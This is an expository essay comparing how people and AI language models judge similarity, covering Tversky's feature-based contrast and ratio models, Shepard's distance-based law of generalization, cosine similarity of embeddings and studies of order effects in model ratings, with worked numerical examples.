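# Asymmetric and context-dependent similarity in people and AI models

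## Similarity judgments, embeddings and how each is measured

In a similarity judgment, a person states how alike two things are by giving a rating or making a choice. Psychologists have long used these judgments to work out how people organize what they know, and AI researchers now collect them from models as well. Unlike the distance between two towns, judged similarity can differ by direction. Amos Tversky reported in *Features of Similarity* (1977) that people rate North Korea as more similar to China than China to North Korea. Judgments also change depending on what other things are present.

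A language model encodes each word as a list of numbers, and researchers usually measure how similar two words are by taking the cosine of the angle between their lists. The cosine is the same for North Korea and China whichever comes first. But a model could still show the human asymmetry when a researcher asks it how similar the two countries are, because its answer may not follow the cosine.

### The axioms of distance

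The comparison with distance has an exact form. In mathematics a distance is a function d that obeys three rules, the metric axioms:

- Minimality: d(a, b) ≥ d(a, a) = 0. The letter E is at distance zero from itself, and so is every other letter.
- Symmetry: d(a, b) = d(b, a). North Korea is exactly as far from China as China is from North Korea.
- The triangle inequality: d(a, b) + d(b, c) ≥ d(a, c). If Jamaica is near Cuba and Cuba is near Russia, Jamaica cannot be very far from Russia.

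Tversky doubted all three axioms as rules for human similarity, though not with equal confidence. In recognition experiments, people sometimes identify an object as another object more often than as itself, which is a problem for minimality. Against the triangle inequality, he noted that Jamaica resembles Cuba because they are neighbours, and Cuba resembled the Russia of 1977 in its politics, but Jamaica and Russia hardly resemble each other. Tversky conceded that such examples do not strictly refute the axiom, because it adds distances together and a ranking of pairs by similarity does not determine those sums. One could also object that the example switches from geography to politics. Symmetry is much easier to test, since a researcher need only ask the same question in both orders.

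### Embeddings, dot products and cosines

An embedding is the list of numbers, or vector, that a model uses to encode a word, an image or a text. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) starts with the simplest kind, which counts how often other words occur near a given word. In Wikipedia, "computer" occurs near "information" 3,325 times and near "digital" 1,670 times, but near "cherry" only twice. These counts make up the word's vector. Words that occur near the same words get similar vectors, and because such words also tend to have similar meanings, the closeness of two vectors can be used to measure similarity in meaning. Newer methods learn shorter vectors, typically of 50 to 1,000 numbers, whose individual entries have no clear interpretation.

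Two invented vectors are enough to show the arithmetic. Let North Korea be (3, 4) and China (8, 6). The dot product multiplies the matching entries and adds the results:

3 × 8 + 4 × 6 = 48

A vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which makes 5 for North Korea and 10 for China. The cosine is the dot product divided by both lengths:

48 / (5 × 10) = 0.96

A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction, 0 means that they are at right angles, and −1 means that they point in opposite directions. Swapping the countries changes neither the 48 nor the 0.96.

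Jurafsky and Martin prefer the cosine to the dot product because the dot product favours long vectors, and frequent words have longer vectors in count-based embeddings. In the toy example, North Korea's dot product with itself is 25, which is lower than its dot product with China. By this measure the country is more similar to China than to itself, so minimality fails. The cosine avoids this problem because the cosine of any vector with itself is 1. If both vectors are scaled to length 1, one minus their cosine equals half the squared straight-line distance between them (both are 0.04 in this example). This identity is central to *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026). The squared distance can break the triangle inequality, but the straight-line distance between the scaled vectors obeys all three axioms and ranks a word's neighbours in the same order as the cosine. Ranking neighbours by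 cosine is therefore equivalent to ranking them by a true distance, which assumes the symmetry that Tversky questioned.

### Ways of eliciting similarity

The simplest way to measure similarity is to ask people to rate it. In SimLex-999, a dataset Jurafsky and Martin use as an example, people rated word pairs from 0 to 10, with "vanish" and "disappear" at 9.8 and "hole" and "agreement" at 0.3. Whether a rating can reveal asymmetry depends on how the question is worded. Tversky distinguished asking how similar a and b are to each other, which has no direction, from asking how similar a is to b, which makes a the subject and b the referent. People may weigh the subject and referent differently. To detect asymmetry, a study has to ask the directional question in both orders, usually to separate groups.

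Both forms have also been used with language models. Uprety, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Context Effects in Similarity Judgements in Large Language Models*, prompted models to "assess the degree to which" one country is similar to another on a scale from 0 to 20, and in a variant asked how similar the two countries are. *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space* (2025) used only a non-directional question, "how visually similar are these two rocks?", for 64,620 pairs of images. That question suits a study of what rocks look like, but it makes neither rock the subject of the comparison.

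A practical weakness of ratings is that people use the scale differently. Triplet tasks avoid this problem by asking participants to choose among three items. In the anchored version, participants decide which of two items is more similar to a third, the anchor. In the odd-one-out version, they pick the item least like the other two. Hebart and colleagues collected odd-one-out choices for the 1,854 object categories in the THINGS collection, and *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) uses 4,578,093 of them.

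The two versions are not equivalent for measuring asymmetry, although *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025), which collected triplet choices from 77 models, describes them as equivalent. *Ordinal Characterization of Similarity Judgments* (Victor, Aguilar and Waraich, 2025) works out what anchored choices can show. Suppose that people find y closer than z to the anchor x, z closer than x to the anchor y, and x closer than y to the anchor z. No symmetric distance can produce these choices, because xy would have to be shorter than xz, xz shorter than yz, and yz shorter than xy. This pattern can appear only if each item serves as the anchor, and an asymmetry too small to change any choice goes undetected.

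Odd-one-out answers to a single trio cannot form that loop, because each choice picks out a pair without giving it a direction. People would have to reject z more often than y, x more often than z, and y more often than x, which is impossible for any three frequencies. Loops across several overlapping trios are possible, but they would more naturally point to the influence of the third item, which is a context effect.

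Researchers can also infer similarity from mistakes, since people mix up similar things more often. (The methods paper *Inverse MDS* lists the time people need to tell two things apart as another indirect measure.) In an experiment by Tversky and Yoav Cohen, participants saw two letters in quick succession and pressed a key for "same" or "different". One letter was a fixed standard. People wrongly answered "same" 17.1% of the time when the standard contained the other letter, as E contains F, and 12.4% of the time when the other letter contained the standard. Tversky also reanalysed an older study of Morse code, with 555 comparisons between signals of unequal length. In 336 of these, people confused the two signals more often when the shorter one came first, and in 181 they did so more often when the longer one came first. The Morse result is good evidence of asymmetry but weaker evidence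 for Tversky's explanation of it, because the task didn't specify in advance which signal was the subject of the comparison.

In word association, the loosest method, a person sees one word and replies with another. People reply "tiger" to "leopard" more often than they reply "leopard" to "tiger". This asymmetry may not reflect similarity, since "tiger" is the more common word and may come to mind more easily. Tversky acknowledged this alternative explanation but found it less convincing when people choose from a fixed set of answers.

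A study can also collect asymmetric ratings and then lose the asymmetry in analysis. Psychologists often turn ratings into a map by multidimensional scaling, which places items as points so that similar items lie close together. The distance between two points on the map is the same in both directions, even if the ratings were not. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, describe how this procedure recovers the colour wheel from the colour ratings of language models trained largely on text. They also note that Tversky's objection to spatial models bears on AI systems that store information as vectors.

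### Vectors, similarity function and stated rating

The claim that a model "represents A as similar to B" can be about the geometry of the model's vectors, the similarity function a researcher applies to them, or the rating the model gives when asked how similar A is to B. A finding about one may not hold for the others.

The same vectors can yield asymmetric scores under a different similarity function. Feng and Watanabe (2026), in *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?*, study search systems, which compare a query with documents. The cosine divides the dot product by both vectors' lengths, and the plain dot product divides by neither, so they also tried dividing by only one. With the toy vectors, dividing by the query's length gives 48 / 5 = 9.6 when North Korea is the query and China the document, and 48 / 10 = 4.8 the other way round. This asymmetry runs in the same direction as the human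 one, because China has the longer vector, but the study measured search quality and did not test human asymmetries. It found that dividing by one length is useful where the two sides play different roles, as in search, and that the cosine is better suited to tasks that treat them as interchangeable. *Tversky Neural Networks* (2025) builds Tversky's own formula, which compares shared and distinctive features, into networks as a trainable function.

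Word2vec, an older method that Jurafsky and Martin explain in detail, learns two vectors for every word, one for the word as a target and one for the word as a neighbour of other words. The dot product of "leopard" as target with "tiger" as neighbour can differ from the dot product with the roles reversed. Users commonly add each word's two vectors together or discard one, which removes this asymmetry. Word2vec also gives a word the same vectors wherever it occurs, whereas current language models compute a new vector for it in each text. In these models, the cosine between two words' vectors can change with context, but it is symmetric within any one context.

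In *Cat, Rat, Meow*, Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2025) tested how closely a model's answers follow its vectors, using 2,539 anchored triplets of words for which they had a majority human choice. For each model, they recorded which of the other two words had the higher cosine with the anchor. They also asked instruction-tuned models the question in words. In Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, the cosines matched the human majority 80% of the time, while the answers matched it 48% of the time, which is about chance. Only 1% of the answers were invalid, so formatting errors don't explain the gap. For Qwen 2.5 7B, both figures were 79%. Individual people agreed with the majority 82% of the time. The comparison somewhat favors the vectors, because each cosine figure comes from the model's best-performing layer.

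A finer measure still finds a gap between models' answers and their internal vectors. In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) had eight models of 7 to 14 billion parameters pick the two words most related to a cue from a list of 16, over a vocabulary of 5,000 nouns. They used the pattern of answers to score the similarity of each pair of words, then compared the scores with the cosine between the model's vectors for those words. The average correlation was 0.43, and it fell to 0.18 when the models gave free associations instead of choosing from a list. A model's vectors correlated more strongly with the pooled vectors of the other seven models, at 0.74, than with its own answers. These models are small by 2026 standards, and the study leaves open how closely the largest models' answers track their vectors.

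Order can affect stated ratings too. Uprety and colleagues found that some models rated a pair of countries differently when the names were swapped, though only in a minority of the settings they tried. This could happen even if the models computed their ratings by applying a symmetric function to their vectors. A language model of this type reads from left to right, so it computes the vector for the second country from text that already includes the first. Swapping the names therefore changes the vectors, which could change the function's value.

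These distinctions matter for research on representational alignment, which *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) defines as the extent to which the internal representations of two systems agree. Nobody can read a person's representations directly, so researchers often compare people's judgments with cosines between a model's vectors. For instance, to score a vision model on the THINGS choices, *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* takes the two images whose vectors have the highest cosine as the model's choice of similar pair. Cosine is the same in both directions, so the model's score cannot reflect any asymmetry the human data might contain.

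Researchers also use similarity to explain how a model handles new cases. For example, developers train a reward model on human comparisons of responses to predict which response people would prefer. The model must also score responses that nobody compared. Researchers often describe this generalization as similarity to past cases, because a network tends to give a new input about the same output as training inputs with nearby vectors. Jurafsky and Martin give the simple example of a program that classifies texts as positive or negative, which can handle a word absent from its training data if it has seen words with similar vectors. How much this explains depends on whether anyone can say which past cases count as similar before seeing the output.

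## The view that similarity is distance in a space

One way to say in advance which cases count as similar is to give each case a position in a space and measure the distances between them. The psychologist Roger Shepard developed this view furthest. In his theory, a person's mind places every tone, colour or animal at some point, and two things seem alike to the extent that their points are close. A few coordinates per item would then explain both how people rate similarity and how they apply what they learn about one case to another. Tversky's asymmetries seem to refute this view directly, because the distance between two points is the same in both directions. Its defenders have several replies, which differ in how much of the original idea they keep.

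### Multidimensional scaling

Psychologists infer the items' positions by multidimensional scaling. This method takes a symmetric table of distances between all pairs of items and places the items as points in a space of few dimensions, so that the distances between the points match the table as closely as possible (Epping, Fisher and colleagues, 2023, *A Quantum Geometric Framework for Modeling Color Similarity Judgments*).

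Suppose people's ratings put three tones at distances 1, 1 and 2 from one another. The tones fit on a line, with one of them halfway between the other two. If all three distances are 1, the tones form a triangle, which needs a plane. Four tones all at distance 1 from one another need three dimensions. So ratings that fit into two or three dimensions have a structure that most tables of numbers lack. For example, twenty items have 190 pairs, and a two-dimensional map has to reproduce all 190 distances from only 40 coordinates. Some versions of the procedure use only the rank order of the ratings, so they don't assume any particular curve relating similarity to distance.

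### Shepard's law of generalization

Shepard used such maps to study generalization, the tendency to respond to a new stimulus in the way one has learned to respond to an old one. In a 1987 paper he argued that the same curve appears across many experiments with people and animals:

g(d) = e^(−kd)

Here d is the distance between the old stimulus and the new one, g is the strength of generalization, and k sets how quickly g falls with distance. With k = 1, g is 0.37 at distance 1, 0.14 at distance 2 and 0.05 at distance 3. Each additional unit of distance reduces g by the same proportion.

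Shepard and Kannappan briefly set out Shepard's explanation for the curve in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*. Suppose an animal eats an unfamiliar berry and finds it nourishing. The berry belongs to some natural kind, whose members occupy what Shepard called the consequential region of the space. The animal knows that this region includes the berry, but not how large the region is or where it ends. The chance that a second berry is also nourishing is the chance that the region includes it too.

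Let the berries differ only in colour, along a single line. If the region is 4 units long, it covers a berry 1 unit away in three quarters of its possible positions, a berry 3 units away in one quarter, and a berry 5 units away in none. In general the chance is 1 − d/s for a region of length s, as long as s is greater than d. The animal doesn't know s, so it has to average over all lengths, and long regions get extra weight because they were more likely to cover the first berry. If p(s) is the prior probability of length s, the average is

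g(d) = ∫ (s − d) p(s) ds ÷ ∫ s p(s) ds

where the first integral runs over lengths greater than d and the second over all lengths. Suppose that p(s) = k·e^(−ks), which is the prior that assumes least beyond an average length. The result is then exactly e^(−kd), and other reasonable priors give curves close to it.

This derivation is probably the best argument for the geometric view. It starts from a problem that any learner faces, so the curve should hold for very different learners. *Shepard's Universal Law Supported by Honeybees in Spatial Generalization* reports that it holds for bees, both for distance from a landmark and for direction to it. The scales in that study came from theory, which eases the worry that the scaling procedure had shaped the curve.

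Shepard and Kannappan also built a small neural network that carries out the averaging. Twenty input units stood for twenty stimuli in a row, such as tones of rising pitch, and each hidden unit stood for a possible region. After training on stimulus 10, the network's response fell off exponentially on both sides. They had made the connection weights fall off exponentially with the size of the region, so this result isn't independent support for the law. In a more informative simulation, they trained ten responses in succession on the same five stimuli and let the connections from the input units change as well. This stretched the space at the edges of the group, so a new response trained on one of the five stimuli generalized less across those edges than it would have before.

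The curve is symmetric because of the further assumption that regions are on average no larger or more crowded in one part of the space than in another. Shepard and Kannappan suggest that natural selection would favour such a space. Without this assumption, generalization from x to y is the chance that a region covers both, divided by the chance that it covers x. Generalization from y to x has the same numerator, but is divided by the chance that a region covers y, which may be different. If twice as many candidate regions cover y as cover x, generalization from x to y is twice as strong as generalization from y to x. So Shepard's theory could accommodate some asymmetry if the space were less regular.

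### How robust the asymmetries are

A defender can also question how much asymmetry there is to explain. Aguilar and Medin (1999), in *Asymmetries of comparison*, asked 84 students to rate the similarity of animals and countries on a scale from 1 to 9, with separate groups for the two directions. Other participants had agreed strongly about which item in each pair was larger, so the items seemed to differ in prominence, as Tversky's explanation requires. But when the lists contained only animals and countries, the average rating for the animals was 4.88 in both directions, and the averages for the countries were 5.48 and 5.39. Five of the country pairs came from Tversky's own study. Asking how similar two countries were "with respect to size" didn't produce an asymmetry either. The ratings showed an asymmetry only in the last experiment, in which each participant rated pairs in both directions.

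These results weaken the case against treating similarity as distance, but don't eliminate it. Epping and colleagues found several asymmetries when people rated colour patches shown one after the other, even though nobody knows more about one patch than another. The errors with letters and Morse signals that Tversky reported don't depend on ratings. A theory of similarity still has to allow for asymmetry, but it doesn't have to predict a large asymmetry for every unequal pair.

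### Attention weights

Robert Nosofsky's 1986 model deals with changes in judgment by letting the space stretch. Each dimension has an attention weight, and in a simple version with two dimensions the distance is

d(x, y) = w₁|x₁ − y₁| + w₂|x₂ − y₂|

where the weights add up to 1. Similarity then falls exponentially with d, as in Shepard's law.

Attention weights can explain Tversky's example of Jamaica, Cuba and Russia. Suppose the first dimension is location and the second is politics, with Jamaica at (0, 0), Cuba at (0, 1) and Russia at (1, 1). Someone who compares Jamaica with Cuba may think mostly of location. If location has a weight of 0.9 and politics 0.1, the distance between them is 0.1. Someone who compares Cuba with Russia may think mostly of politics. If the weights are swapped, this distance is also 0.1. The distance between Jamaica and Russia is 1 with either set of weights.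 Together, these three distances violate the triangle inequality, but the inequality holds when the weights stay the same for all three comparisons.

This reply would explain little if the weights could take any values. Nosofsky suggested that the weights reflect attention, which people shift to the dimensions that separate the categories as they learn to classify things. He could estimate the positions from people's errors in naming individual stimuli, then test whether a change of weights explained their errors in classifying the same stimuli. Researchers have since tried context-dependent weights on image embeddings.

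Fixed weights can't explain asymmetry, because |x₁ − y₁| equals |y₁ − x₁| whatever w₁ is. The weights would have to change with the direction of the question. Distance also counts only differences, so a property that two items share adds nothing to it, however important that property is. Verguts, Ameel and Storms tested an alternative by replacing the geometric distance in ALCOVE, a classification model that learns attention weights, with a rule that matches features. The new model did better than the original in two experiments in which some items lacked features, and at least as well on a data set with no missing features. For at least some materials, feature lists seem to describe people's classifications better than coordinates do.

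### Density and item biases

Carol Krumhansl proposed in 1978 that judged distance also depends on how crowded the space is around each item:

D(x, y) = d(x, y) + α·δ(x) + β·δ(y)

The density δ is the number of other items within some radius. Krumhansl reasoned that prominent things have many features and therefore share features with many other things, which puts them in crowded regions. Suppose North Korea and China are at distance 4, North Korea has 1 neighbour and China has 5, α = 0.4, and β = 0.2. The judged distance from North Korea to China is 4 + 0.4 + 1 = 5.4, and from China to North Korea it is 4 + 2 + 0.2 = 6.2, so North Korea is judged more similar to China than China is to North Korea, as Tversky found.

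In 1988, Gregory Ashby and Nancy Perrin got the same result from nearly the opposite assumption. Their theory represents each item as a cloud of possible perceptions. People know less about North Korea, so its cloud is more diffuse and overlaps more with the region in which people would recognize China. The example is a weak test of either theory if crowding around China and limited knowledge of North Korea both give the right answer.

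In 1991 Nosofsky pointed out that many of these models are closely related to one that Eric Holman had proposed in 1979. As Johannesson (1997), in *Modelling Asymmetric Similarity with Prominence*, presents it, the observed similarity of i to j is

p(i, j) = F[s(i, j) + r(i) + c(j)]

where s is a symmetric similarity, r and c are biases that belong to single items, and F is any increasing function. Krumhansl's model has this form, with the two density terms as the biases. Tversky's formula has it too if the weights of features simply add up. Asymmetry that fits this form therefore gives no reason to prefer features to distances.

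The biases may have little to do with similarity. Johannesson reanalysed an experiment in which people had an incentive to underestimate how loud sounds were. A symmetric model had an average relative error of 12.2, compared with 0.17 for a model with one prominence value for each sound. The incentive gave people a reason to name softer sounds, but there is little reason to think it changed which sounds were alike.

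Johannesson's own model multiplies the symmetric similarity of i and j by the prominence of j and divides it by the prominence of i. It fits six people's ratings of the similarity between nine countries with an error of 0.043, against 0.154 for a symmetric model. However, it uses 44 free parameters (36 symmetric similarities and eight relative prominences) to fit 72 ratings. Johannesson also tested how well the models predicted withheld ratings. The asymmetric models matched or beat the symmetric model's best performance only when about 15 or fewer of the 72 ratings were withheld. The prominences remain unexplained. In a similar study of colours, pure red was not the most prominent, although one might expect the most typical colour to be.

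### Asymmetric choices from symmetric vectors

Item biases need not be extra parameters. They can arise from the space itself when a person or a model chooses among several options. Take four items with these vectors:

a = (1, 0, 0), b = (1, 1, 1), c = (0, 1, 0), d = (0, 0, 1)

The dot product of a and b is 1 in both orders. The dot product of b with either c or d is also 1, while that of a with either is 0. Suppose someone presents one item and asks which of the other three goes best with it. A softmax turns scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

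P(b given a) = e¹ / (e¹ + e⁰ + e⁰) = 2.72 / 4.72 ≈ 0.58

P(a given b) = e¹ / (e¹ + e¹ + e¹) = 2.72 / 8.15 ≈ 0.33

Given a, the best answer is clearly b, but given b, the other three items tie. The greater length of b doesn't cause this asymmetry, because using cosines instead of dot products still gives 0.47 and 0.33.

The asymmetry depends on how many close neighbours each item has. If we add the items (1, −1, 0) and (1, 0, −1), which each have a dot product of 1 with a and 0 with b, both probabilities become 0.27 and the asymmetry disappears. Adding a third item of this kind, (1, −0.5, −0.5), reverses the asymmetry, with P(b given a) at 0.21 and P(a given b) at 0.24. The vectors for a and b don't change in either case. So asymmetric choices, by a person or a model, don't show that the underlying similarities are asymmetric.

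Researchers have tested this route mostly on word associations. *Modelling metric violations in (geometric) conceptual spaces* (Kaushik and Thompson, 2024) objects that it needs a whole vocabulary of competing items, whereas people can judge one pair at a time. With only a and b available, the formula gives a probability of 1 in both directions. The objection seems stronger for ratings than for tasks in which people choose from a list or think of a word, since those tasks involve competitors. One could reply that people who rate North Korea and China also have other countries in mind, but researchers would then have to specify those countries before looking at the ratings.

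### Concepts as subspaces and sets

A model that Emmanuel Pothos and colleagues proposed in 2013 also keeps the geometry, but it represents each concept as a subspace, such as a line or a plane through the origin, instead of a point. Concepts that people know more about have subspaces with more dimensions. The mathematics comes from quantum theory. To compare A with B, the model starts with a vector for the person's state of mind, projects it onto A, and then projects the result onto B. The similarity is the share of the vector's original squared length that remains.

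Suppose China is a horizontal plane and North Korea is the line through (1, 0, 1), which rises out of that plane. The starting vector is (1, 1, 1), whose squared length is 3.

- North Korea to China: the projection onto the line is (1, 0, 1), and its projection onto the plane is (1, 0, 0), with a squared length of 1. The similarity is 1/3.
- China to North Korea: the projection onto the plane is (1, 1, 0), and its projection onto the line is (0.5, 0, 0.5), with a squared length of 0.5. The similarity is 1/6.

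The first projection leaves a squared length of 2 whichever country comes first, so the difference comes from the order of the two projections.

Epping and colleagues fitted versions of this model and of multidimensional scaling to their colour ratings and favoured the subspace model. The best-fitting version also predicted violations of the triangle inequality that they found in the same data. That prediction is more impressive than the model's fit to the asymmetries, because it required no further changes to the model.

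Kaushik and Thompson instead represent a concept as a set of points. To measure the distance from one set to another, they find the nearest point in the second set for each point in the first, and take the largest of these distances. If North Korea has points at 1 and 2 on a line and China has points at 1, 2 and 6, the distance from North Korea to China is 0, because every North Korean point has an exact match. The distance from China to North Korea is 4, because the nearest North Korean point to 6 is 2.

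They tried this on real countries by having ChatGPT write 50 phrases about each one and encoding the phrases with BERT, an older language model. They compared the results with the ratings that 198 people gave to 334 ordered pairs. Their measure predicted the asymmetries in the ratings better than the softmax formula did. Phrases listing everything great about a country worked best for the asymmetries, but general descriptions worked best for overall similarity. The result would be more convincing if one set of phrases, chosen beforehand, had worked best for both.

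### What the geometric view still rules out

With a fixed space and no biases, a single reliable asymmetry refutes the view. Item biases allow any one pair to be asymmetric in either direction, but they don't allow every combination of asymmetries. In Holman's formula, i is more similar to j than j is to i exactly when c(j) − r(j) is greater than c(i) − r(i), so the asymmetries must follow a ranking of the items. If North Korea is more similar to China than the reverse, and China is more similar to Russia than the reverse, then North Korea must be more similar to Russia than the reverse. The opposite asymmetry would form a loop, which the softmax formula also rules out as long as the set of items stays the same.

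The test that Victor and colleagues describe also works when items have biases. It checks whether anchored choices among three items form a loop. In a loop, each item wins one of the three comparisons and loses another, so its bias cancels out. A loop in either direction would therefore count against distances with item biases, and also against Tversky's formula when the weights of features add up. Johannesson notes that Nosofsky himself discussed asymmetries that item biases can't describe.

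Even these tests cannot rule out the view if the attention weights may change with every question. A defender can then explain the loop in anchored choices by saying that people attended to a different dimension for each anchor. With enough dimensions, some choice of weights would fit almost any set of answers. The view makes testable predictions only if something other than those answers fixes the weights, such as the categories people are learning. This should be easier to arrange with an AI model than with a person, because a researcher can read the model's vectors, fix the weights and the list of options, and write down the predicted choices before asking the model anything.

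## The view that similarity is a comparison of features

Tversky proposed that people judge similarity by comparing features rather than distances in a space. A person comparing two countries draws on what they know about each, and the countries seem alike to the extent that the same things are true of both. The direction of the comparison matters because people think harder about the country they were asked about. Holman's item biases can produce the same asymmetries when combined with distances, but the feature theory offers a reason for the biases and also lets shared properties add to similarity.

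### Matching, monotonicity and independence

The theory represents each object as a set of features, A for object a and B for object b. A feature can be a part (such as a mouth), a concrete property (such as colour) or an abstract one (such as complexity). People know far more about a country than they use in any one judgment, so Tversky assumed that they first select a short list of features that suit the task. The theory describes only how they use that list.

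Two objects give three sets to work with. A∩B contains the features that both objects have, A−B those that only a has, and B−A those that only b has. The main assumptions are:

- Matching: the similarity of a to b depends on these three sets and nothing else.
- Monotonicity: adding shared features or removing distinctive ones raises similarity. If the features of a block letter are its straight lines, E is more similar to F than to I, because E and F share more lines. I is more similar to F than to E, because F has fewer lines that I lacks.
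- Independence: each set makes its contribution regardless of what is in the others.

Independence is the strongest of the three assumptions. Tversky illustrated it with drawings of faces. In one pair, both faces have a round profile and only the first smiles. In the other, both have a sharp profile and only the first frowns. In both pairs, only the second face has a straight eyebrow. If people find the round pair more alike, independence implies that they still will after a curved eyebrow replaces the straight one in both pairs. The assumption would fail if, for example, a curved eyebrow stood out more next to a frowning face than next to a smiling one.

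A failure of this kind would not necessarily refute the theory, because the experimenter has to choose the features, and the assumption may hold for one list and fail for another. Tversky acknowledged that any experiment tests the assumptions and the choice of features together.

### The contrast model

With two further technical assumptions, Tversky proved that a single formula, the contrast model, reproduces the order in which people rank pairs by similarity:

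S(a, b) = θf(A∩B) − αf(A−B) − βf(B−A)

The function f gives the weight of a set of features, and the non-negative numbers θ, α and β determine how much each of the three sets counts. An object's salience, f(A), is the weight of all its features. According to Tversky, salience grows with intensity, frequency, familiarity, good form and the amount of information an object carries. Both f and the three numbers can change with the task and the other items in view, and the diagnosticity effect is one such change.

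The theorem resembles the one that underlies expected utility in economics, where a person whose preferences obey certain axioms behaves as if maximizing a numerical utility. A person whose similarity judgments obey the axioms of this theorem behaves as if adding and subtracting weights of features. The zero point and unit of S are arbitrary, so a negative similarity has no special meaning.

Different values of θ, α and β give different notions of similarity. If θ is 1 and the other two are 0, only shared features count. If θ is 0 and the other two are 1, only differences count, and similarity is the negative of f(A−B) + f(B−A). When f of a set is the sum of its features' weights, f(A−B) + f(B−A) is a distance, because it is symmetric, is zero for identical sets and obeys the triangle inequality. So the contrast model contains one version of the geometric view as a special case.

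### The focusing hypothesis

To explain asymmetry, Tversky suggested that people who judge how similar a is to b focus on the subject, a, so its distinctive features count for more than those of the referent, b. In the formula, this focusing hypothesis is α > β. Subtracting the similarity of b to a from the similarity of a to b gives

S(a, b) − S(b, a) = (α − β) × [f(B−A) − f(A−B)]

The shared features cancel. If feature weights are additive, the bracket equals f(B) − f(A), the difference in salience between the two objects. So with α greater than β, a is more similar to b than b is to a exactly when b is more salient than a.

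In the example of North Korea and China, suppose that their shared features weigh 4, North Korea's own features weigh 2, and China's own weigh 6. Let θ = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2.

- North Korea to China: 4 − 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 6 = 1.2
- China to North Korea: 4 − 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 2 = −1.2

China's many distinctive features reduce the similarity more when China is the subject. The gap of 2.4 is the difference between α and β (0.6) times the difference in salience (10 − 6 = 4). If someone asks how similar the two countries are to each other, neither is the subject, so there is no reason for α and β to differ. With both at 0.5, the similarity is 0 in either order.

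In the equation, asymmetry is the product of a difference in salience and a difference in focus, so it vanishes if either difference is zero. Someone who reads "how similar is North Korea to China?" as a question about the pair will give the same answer if the countries are swapped, however much better known China is.

### The ratio model

Tversky also considered a second formula, which keeps similarity between 0 and 1:

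S(a, b) = f(A∩B) / [f(A∩B) + αf(A−B) + βf(B−A)]

With the same numbers, North Korea's similarity to China is 4 / 6.8 = 0.59, and China's similarity to North Korea is 4 / 9.2 = 0.43. The condition for asymmetry is the same as before.

Several older measures are special cases of the ratio model. With α = β = 1, similarity is the weight of the shared features divided by the weight of all features that either country has, which is 4 / 12. With α = 1 and β = 0, it is the fraction of the subject's features that the referent shares, which is 4 / 6 for North Korea and 4 / 10 for China. This version has the same form as Shepard's rule for generalization in an uneven space, which divides the chance that a region covers both stimuli by the chance that it covers the first. A Bayesian account of generalization can therefore also lead to the ratio model.

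The two formulas give different predictions when people know more about both items. If every weight in the example doubles, the ratios stay the same, but the contrast model's values become 2.4 and −2.4. So the contrast model predicts larger asymmetries between well-known things, if their features keep the same proportions.

### The original experiments

Tversky and Itamar Gati tested the prediction on Israeli students with 21 pairs of countries, such as Belgium and Luxembourg, in which they expected one country to seem more prominent. A first group of 69 students mostly picked the expected country as the more prominent one. Another 69 chose between two wordings for each pair. For every pair, most of this second group preferred the wording with the less prominent country as the subject. For example, 66 preferred "North Korea is similar to Red China" and 3 preferred the reverse.

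Two further groups of 77 rated the pairs on a 20-point scale, with the order of the countries in each pair reversed for the second group. Ratings were higher on average when the more prominent country was the referent (t(20) = 2.92, a difference that would arise by chance in fewer than one in a hundred such studies). Separate students had judged prominence beforehand, so the ratings could have contradicted the theory.

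Ratings of difference also fit the theory. If a prominent country has more features of its own, and the subject's features count for more in a comparison, people should rate the prominent country as more different from the obscure one than the obscure one is from it. Two groups of 23 students rated how different the same countries were, and their average ratings showed this asymmetry (t(20) = 2.72).

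Geometric figures gave a similar result. Tversky proposed that good form makes a figure more salient, even though well-formed figures are usually simpler and might be expected to have fewer features and less weight. He proposed that complexity decides only when two figures are about equally well formed. He tested eight pairs that differed in form and eight that were about equally well formed but differed in complexity. In every pair, most people chose the supposedly more salient figure as the referent, and two groups of 67 gave higher similarity ratings when it was the referent (t(15) = 2.94). The notion of salience is loose enough to allow form to be ranked above complexity, and this ranking was a substantive guess that the results supported. But it means that one can't determine an object's salience by counting its parts.

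In Tversky and Cohen's experiment with block letters, 32 people each judged 240 pairs by answering "same" or "different" instead of giving ratings. They wrongly answered "same" more often when the fixed standard contained the other letter, which fits the focusing hypothesis if the standard is the referent and the other letter the subject. They didn't have to name the letters, so they could not favour one letter's name over another. An extra stroke may be easier to notice than a missing one. That is close to what the focusing hypothesis states, but it might be a fact about vision that has little to do with how people compare countries.

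The Morse signals also fit the theory, and the effect was somewhat larger when one signal formed part of the other. In 128 of 195 such comparisons, people confused the signals more often when the shorter one came first, and in 55 they did so more often when the longer one came first. People showed the same tendency in Myron Wish's later study of tone patterns, by 241 cases to 117. Wish, too, did not specify which signal was the subject.

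Eleanor Rosch had found related asymmetries with prototypes, the best examples of a category. People preferred "103 is virtually 100" to "100 is virtually 103". When Rosch fixed one item on a board and asked people to put another at a suitable distance, they put an off-red closer to a fixed pure red than a pure red to a fixed off-red. Rosch attributed these asymmetries to the special role of prototypes in thought, while Tversky attributed them to the salience of prototypes. Tversky's explanation also predicts asymmetry between two imperfect examples if one is more salient. The two explanations are nearly the same if an item can be more or less prototypical.

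### Shared features and differences

Shared features distinguish the two views better than asymmetry does, because only the feature theory gives them any weight. Tversky asked 48 people to rate the similarity of all 66 pairs of twelve vehicles and 40 others to list the vehicles' features. The number of shared features correlated 0.68 with rated similarity, while the number of distinctive features correlated only −0.36. If people were measuring distances, the distinctive features should have predicted their ratings better. The comparison is imperfect because people listed whatever came to mind in 70 seconds, so a feature missing from one vehicle's list may not reflect a real difference.

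A further test used sets of four countries, each with a prominent pair and an obscure one. According to Aguilar and Medin, people judged East and West Germany to be both more similar to each other and more different from each other than Sri Lanka and Nepal. The contrast model allows both judgments if people give more weight to shared features when judging similarity and to distinctive features when judging difference.

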